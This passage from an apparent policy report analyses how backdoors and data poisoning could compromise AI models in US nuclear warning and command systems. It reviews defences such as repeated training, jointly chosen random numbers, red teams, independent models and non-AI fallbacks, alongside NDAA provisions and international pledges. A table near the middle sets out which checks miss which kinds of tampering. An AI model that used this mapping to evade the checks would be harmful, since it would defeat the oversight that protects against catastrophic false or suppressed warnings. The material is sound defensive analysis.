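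Repeatable training is harder because both teams need the same data, starting weights, order of examples and random numbers, on hardware and software that do every calculation in the same order. Large training runs rarely meet these conditions. The developers of a small missile-track classifier might meet them on a single machine, though training would be slower.

If two teams separately train the model from the stated data and code and get the same weights, the weights came from that data and code. This rules out later editing of the model file, as well as altered training code on one team's computers, provided the other team obtained its copy separately. It does not rule out data poisoning, because both teams would train the same backdoor into the model.

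Comparing the teams' weights would not reveal the backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues either, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. To prevent that, the teams can choose the numbers together. Each team picks a secret number and publishes its hash. Once both hashes are public, the teams reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither team can steer the result, because its hash commits it to a number before it sees the other team's.

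### Red teams

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI. The team is meant to attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft with a combination of physical changes to objects, adversarial inputs, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. SABER does not cover NC3, but a similar team could test whether a physical trigger works on a warning sensor.

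A red team that receives a finished model, like any other tester, does not know what input would trigger a backdoor. It could learn more by testing the programme's checks. Managers could plant harmless backdoors in copies of the model, or false records in a copy of the archive, and see whether the staff find them.

If the staff found all ten planted backdoors, their true detection rate might still be as low as 74 per cent, since at that rate they would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.74¹⁰) of finding all ten. The exercise would also cover only the kinds of backdoor the managers had thought of.

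### Independent models and a fallback without AI

The agencies recommend combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. If three models vote, an attacker has to corrupt two. But separate teams can make the same mistakes even without tampering.

In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of conventional software fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, each of which used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. In a million tests, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Models that share training data or a simulator would probably have even more in common.

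| Tampering | Signature check on delivery | Repeated training | Independently built model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records in the archive | Misses it | Misses it | May disagree, if it uses other data |
| Altered training code | Misses it | Finds it, if the second team has a clean copy | May disagree |
| Weights edited before signing | Misses it | Finds it | May disagree |
| Weights edited after signing | Finds it | Finds it | May disagree |
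| Backdoor in a shared base model | Misses it | Misses it | May disagree, if it uses another base |

Checking a model against an independent one reveals a backdoor only when the trigger appears and their answers differ. In a warning system, that may not happen until an attack is under way.

A fallback without AI could be rule-based software or a direct display of sensor data. It has to run all the time, because operators would not know when to switch to it. Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when its output conflicts with the model's.

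If an alarm from either the model or the fallback counts as a warning, a backdoored model cannot suppress the warning of a real attack but can cause a false alarm. If both have to agree, the model cannot cause a false alarm alone but can suppress a real warning. Neither rule prevents both failures, so disagreements have to go to people who can look at the sensor data. They need regular practice, and the fallback needs maintenance. The fallback may also perform worse on new missiles, which could be why the model was adopted.

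### Guidance from the Pentagon and NIST

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance for military contractors and the owners of national security systems, among others, so it is relevant to NC3. The guidance is advisory, and the agencies acknowledge that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering the training data of large models, which they call a "best-effort endeavor."

In 2025 NIST, which ran the TrojAI tests, updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life when they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It covers models that predict labels separately from those that generate text or images. A programme can use it to check that it has not overlooked a type of attack, but not to determine how much protection is enough for a nuclear system.

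The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) adapts the department's existing cybersecurity risk-management process to AI, so programmes don't have to learn a separate one. But an approval process designed for ordinary software has to treat each retrained model as a new product, even if none of the surrounding code has changed.

### What US law requires

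Congress sets defence policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). In some provisions it orders an official to do something, while in others it only expresses a view.

| Provision | Content | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 act | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards | None | Statement of policy |
| Section 1512, fiscal 2026 act | Pentagon-wide policy on AI security, and a report to Congress | 16 June and 31 August 2026 | Duty |
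| Section 1513, fiscal 2026 act | Security framework and contract rules for AI suppliers | Status update by 16 June 2026; none for the framework | Duty |
| Section 1533, fiscal 2026 act | Standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses | June 2027 for the method, January 2028 for major systems | Duty |
| Section 499, Title 10 | Assessment of the cyber resilience of nuclear command and control | Every year until the end of 2032 | Duty |

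#### The policy on nuclear AI

The U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* deals most directly with nuclear AI, but it is the weakest provision. It begins with a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. It describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, and urges "particular care" that AI does not make critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

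The section then declares it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. It names three safeguards: how weapons function, how forces validate communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions". It does not assign anyone a task or require a report.

Even as policy, it covers only part of the problem, because all three safeguards concern the weapons and the orders to use them. A President could act on a false warning without breaching any of the three, by making a real decision and sending a valid order for people to carry out.

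#### Duties for the whole department

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025. Its AI-security duties apply to the whole Department of Defense, including the military parts of NC3, but none of those described here is specific to nuclear systems. The Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act's nuclear provisions, *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* (2025), covers missiles, bombers and warheads but mentions no provisions on AI.

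U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for all the department's AI. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in a model file. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Secretary must then report existing gaps to the armed services committees. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline for either the policy or the report.

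U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is more relevant to these threats. It requires a security framework that covers data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats, and that protects source code, model weights, training data and the software used to evaluate a model. The Secretary must then change the Pentagon's procurement rules, or "take other similar action", so that contractors follow the framework. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the enacted text names it only in section 1513.

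Three features limit what section 1513 can achieve:

- It binds companies that have an agreement with the department. The volunteers who maintain a tool like XZ Utils have none.
- It gives priority to the "most highly capable" AI systems, and a small missile-track classifier may not count as one. On the other hand, security must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do, which would put a warning model near the top.
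- The Secretary has to weigh security against the cost of slowing AI down.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, suspect that speed will take priority. They quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June President Trump also ordered a review of procurement to ensure "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models. That order would be hard to reconcile with a policy of waiting for others to discover malicious releases.

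Section 1533 creates a team to assess the department's AI models. The team must assess "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year, by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most consequential systems may have fewer users. A model used only by warning officers at a few command posts could be one of them, although the team might still assess it under the general framework.

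Other sections of the act are narrower. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1532 bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with case-by-case waivers. The ban removes some suppliers but does not address tampering with an American supplier's AI. Section 1507 stops the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams without a certification to Congress. Section 6601 requires the NSA's director to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The NSA already has an office for this work, the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the fiscal 2025 act established the center in law.

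#### The annual assessment of nuclear command

The only binding duty in the table that is specific to NC3 comes from section 499 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Annual assessment of cyber resiliency of nuclear command and control system*, which predates the current interest in AI. At least once a year, the commanders of U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command must jointly assess whether the system could "operate through a cyber attack" from Russia, China or other adversaries.

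Breaking Defense (2020) reported concern in Congress about the classified findings of an early assessment, and officials refused to comment on them. A January 2021 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code, then gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 October 2021 to submit a plan, with a schedule and resources, for carrying out the recommendations.

The commanders' duty covers the whole command and control system, so it should include any AI in that system. But a system with a dormant backdoor may well keep operating through a cyberattack. To find the backdoor, or the weak controls that let it in, the commanders would have to examine how contractors collected the data and trained the model, and the public cannot tell whether they do.

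#### The fiscal 2027 act

The fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) was not yet law on 8 December 2026. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its first version in early June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). On 8 December the committee released a final text of 4,110 pages, but the Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation (Smith, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The two chambers released separate versions that day (Aviation Week, *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain*, 2026). Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

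Two sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) are relevant to tampering, judging by their titles. Section 219 concerns the "cyber hardening" of weapon systems. Section 234 would create a pilot programme for tools that automatically monitor the security of AI data. According to Basumallik and colleagues, earlier committee versions also included reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. Such reports could help staff on one programme learn from tampering discovered in another.

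### Proposals for reviewing nuclear AI

The Federation of American Scientists memo that sets out the tampering argument proposes a standard risk assessment for AI in nuclear systems. Strategic Command, DARPA, the National Nuclear Security Administration and two Pentagon policy offices would write the assessment, and Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for US nuclear weapons, because the council is short of AI expertise, according to the memo.

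The assessment would test AI together with its operators under realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. This could extend the research on automation bias to trained warning officers. The security tests proposed in the memo would simulate a range of known attacks.

That is a weak test for the danger the memo describes, because poisoned data and tampered code enter before anyone can attack the finished system. The assessment would also have to cover how developers obtained and protected the data and code used to build the model, and someone would need the authority to reject a model.

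The Nuclear Threat Initiative makes a broader proposal, that nuclear-armed states carry out fail-safe reviews, which are periodic, independent examinations of a country's nuclear systems meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. Its co-founder Sam Nunn first proposed this in March 2020, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents*. The US Congress ordered a review in December 2021. It ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

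In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that AI requires a new generation of reviews, because earlier ones may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. A backdoor undermines the first and last of these assumptions.

A review could also check whether the two-person rule for nuclear weapons has an equivalent for changing training labels, replacing model files and approving updates.

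The main advantage of fail-safe reviews is that a state can carry one out without negotiating with its rivals. The organisation has held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. But a review describes a system at one moment, and its findings about a model may be out of date after the next retraining. Reviewing the process by which a programme accepts each new version would be more useful.

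An article in War on the Rocks recommends a numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, an idea borrowed from nuclear power regulation. Such a limit would force governments to state how much risk they accept, but it suits accidents better than sabotage. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will fail from records of similar valves. They have no such records for attackers, who target the weakest component at the most damaging time.

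### Pledges between states

The United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly said in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Such pledges address the fear that a machine will launch weapons by itself, but they do not protect against tampering, because a compromised model can mislead the people who still make the decisions. If a backdoor creates convincing signs of an attack, the President may make the wrong decision despite having full control over it. A backdoor could also hide a real attack, in which case the President might not know there was a decision to make until the first weapons detonated.

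The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that human control of the final decision may not stop an AI mistake from leading to disaster. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems are already capable enough to cause such a disaster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that human control loses much of its meaning if AI leaves people so little time that they have to rely on it.

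The 2022 pledge is worded better than the 2024 one because it includes actions that *inform* a decision. But a human who reads a model's output and passes it on might satisfy the pledge. To protect against tampering, it would have to guarantee that this person has evidence that has not been processed by the model.

Under other proposals, nuclear-armed states would promise not to launch cyberattacks on each other's NC3. Each side benefits when its rival's warning system works properly, since a rival that sees a false attack may respond to it. A pledge that covered planting backdoors as well as activating them would also give leaders a reason to forbid their own agencies from keeping backdoors in reserve.

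Enforcing the pledge would be very difficult. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers international limits on nuclear AI unlikely because they would be very hard to verify, even with highly intrusive inspections. A ban on cyberattacks would be harder still to verify, because no state would let a rival inspect its command networks and cyber weapons. Spying and sabotage also require similar access, so a state that found an intruder could not easily tell which was intended. A state could break the pledge unknowingly by attacking a missile-defence sensor that also has a nuclear role. The pledge could discourage deliberate tampering, but states could not safely relax their own precautions because of it.

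### Whether to keep learned models out

The surest way to avoid backdoors in learned models is to ban such models from critical functions. A ban would be easy to state, and a programme could check its own compliance. The programme would also not have to prove that a model has no backdoor, which nobody can yet do for a complex model. Supporters of a ban can point out that missile warning has worked for decades with rules, sensors and trained officers, and that a single failure could be catastrophic.

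Supporters of admitting AI to these systems argue that the current arrangement also has risks. Better software could reduce false alarms, and the Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that AI could give decision-makers more time by processing large amounts of satellite and radar data. In cyber defence, a learned model might detect unusual traffic that no rule describes, including signs of the intrusions that make tampering possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* adds that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some contexts.

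These are mostly claims about what AI could do, not measured results from NC3, but they are plausible enough to count against excluding AI. Even if a ban kept learned models out of the warning software, AI output could still reach leaders because, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out, AI already supports intelligence analysis and other work outside the command system.

Whether to use a learned model depends partly on how the errors it prevents compare with those an attacker could cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that existing software produces one serious false alarm every 20 years and a learned model would halve that rate, preventing 0.025 alarms a year. If every alarm is equally dangerous, using the model is worthwhile as long as sabotage adds fewer than 0.025 a year. But an attacker could time an alarm for a crisis. If that made the alarm 100 times as dangerous, the limit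 would fall to 0.00025 a year, or one in 4,000 years. Nobody can show by testing that the risk of sabotage is that low.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* offers a middle course, with six characteristics of lower-risk uses. Applied to three uses discussed earlier, they give roughly these answers:

| Characteristic | Missile maintenance records | Intrusion detection | Missile-track classification |
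|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal stakes | Usually | No | No |
| Similar commercial uses | Yes | Yes | Few |
| Time for human review | Yes | Sometimes | Minutes at most |
| Clear criteria for evaluation | Yes | Partly | Few real cases to test against |
| Can be isolated if it fails | Yes | Yes, if other monitoring continues | Only if there is a fallback |
| Other measures limit the harm | Technicians inspect the missile | Older security tools | Direct sensor data, if operators see it |

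Maintenance is the easiest use to accept. Intrusion detection is harder to judge, but the case for it is good if the model supplements older tools instead of replacing them. If the model only adds alerts, the older tools still detect any intruder they would have caught without it, though false alarms from the model could overwhelm the staff.

The same restriction could make a learned model more acceptable in missile warning. The model could draw attention to faint tracks or give a second opinion, while officers kept access to rule-based software and direct sensor data whatever the model's score. A backdoor could then waste their time or mislead them, but it could not remove the evidence. Because the model could not delete tracks, much of the promised reduction in false tracks would be lost. The arrangement would also protect officers only if they kept looking at the other evidence.
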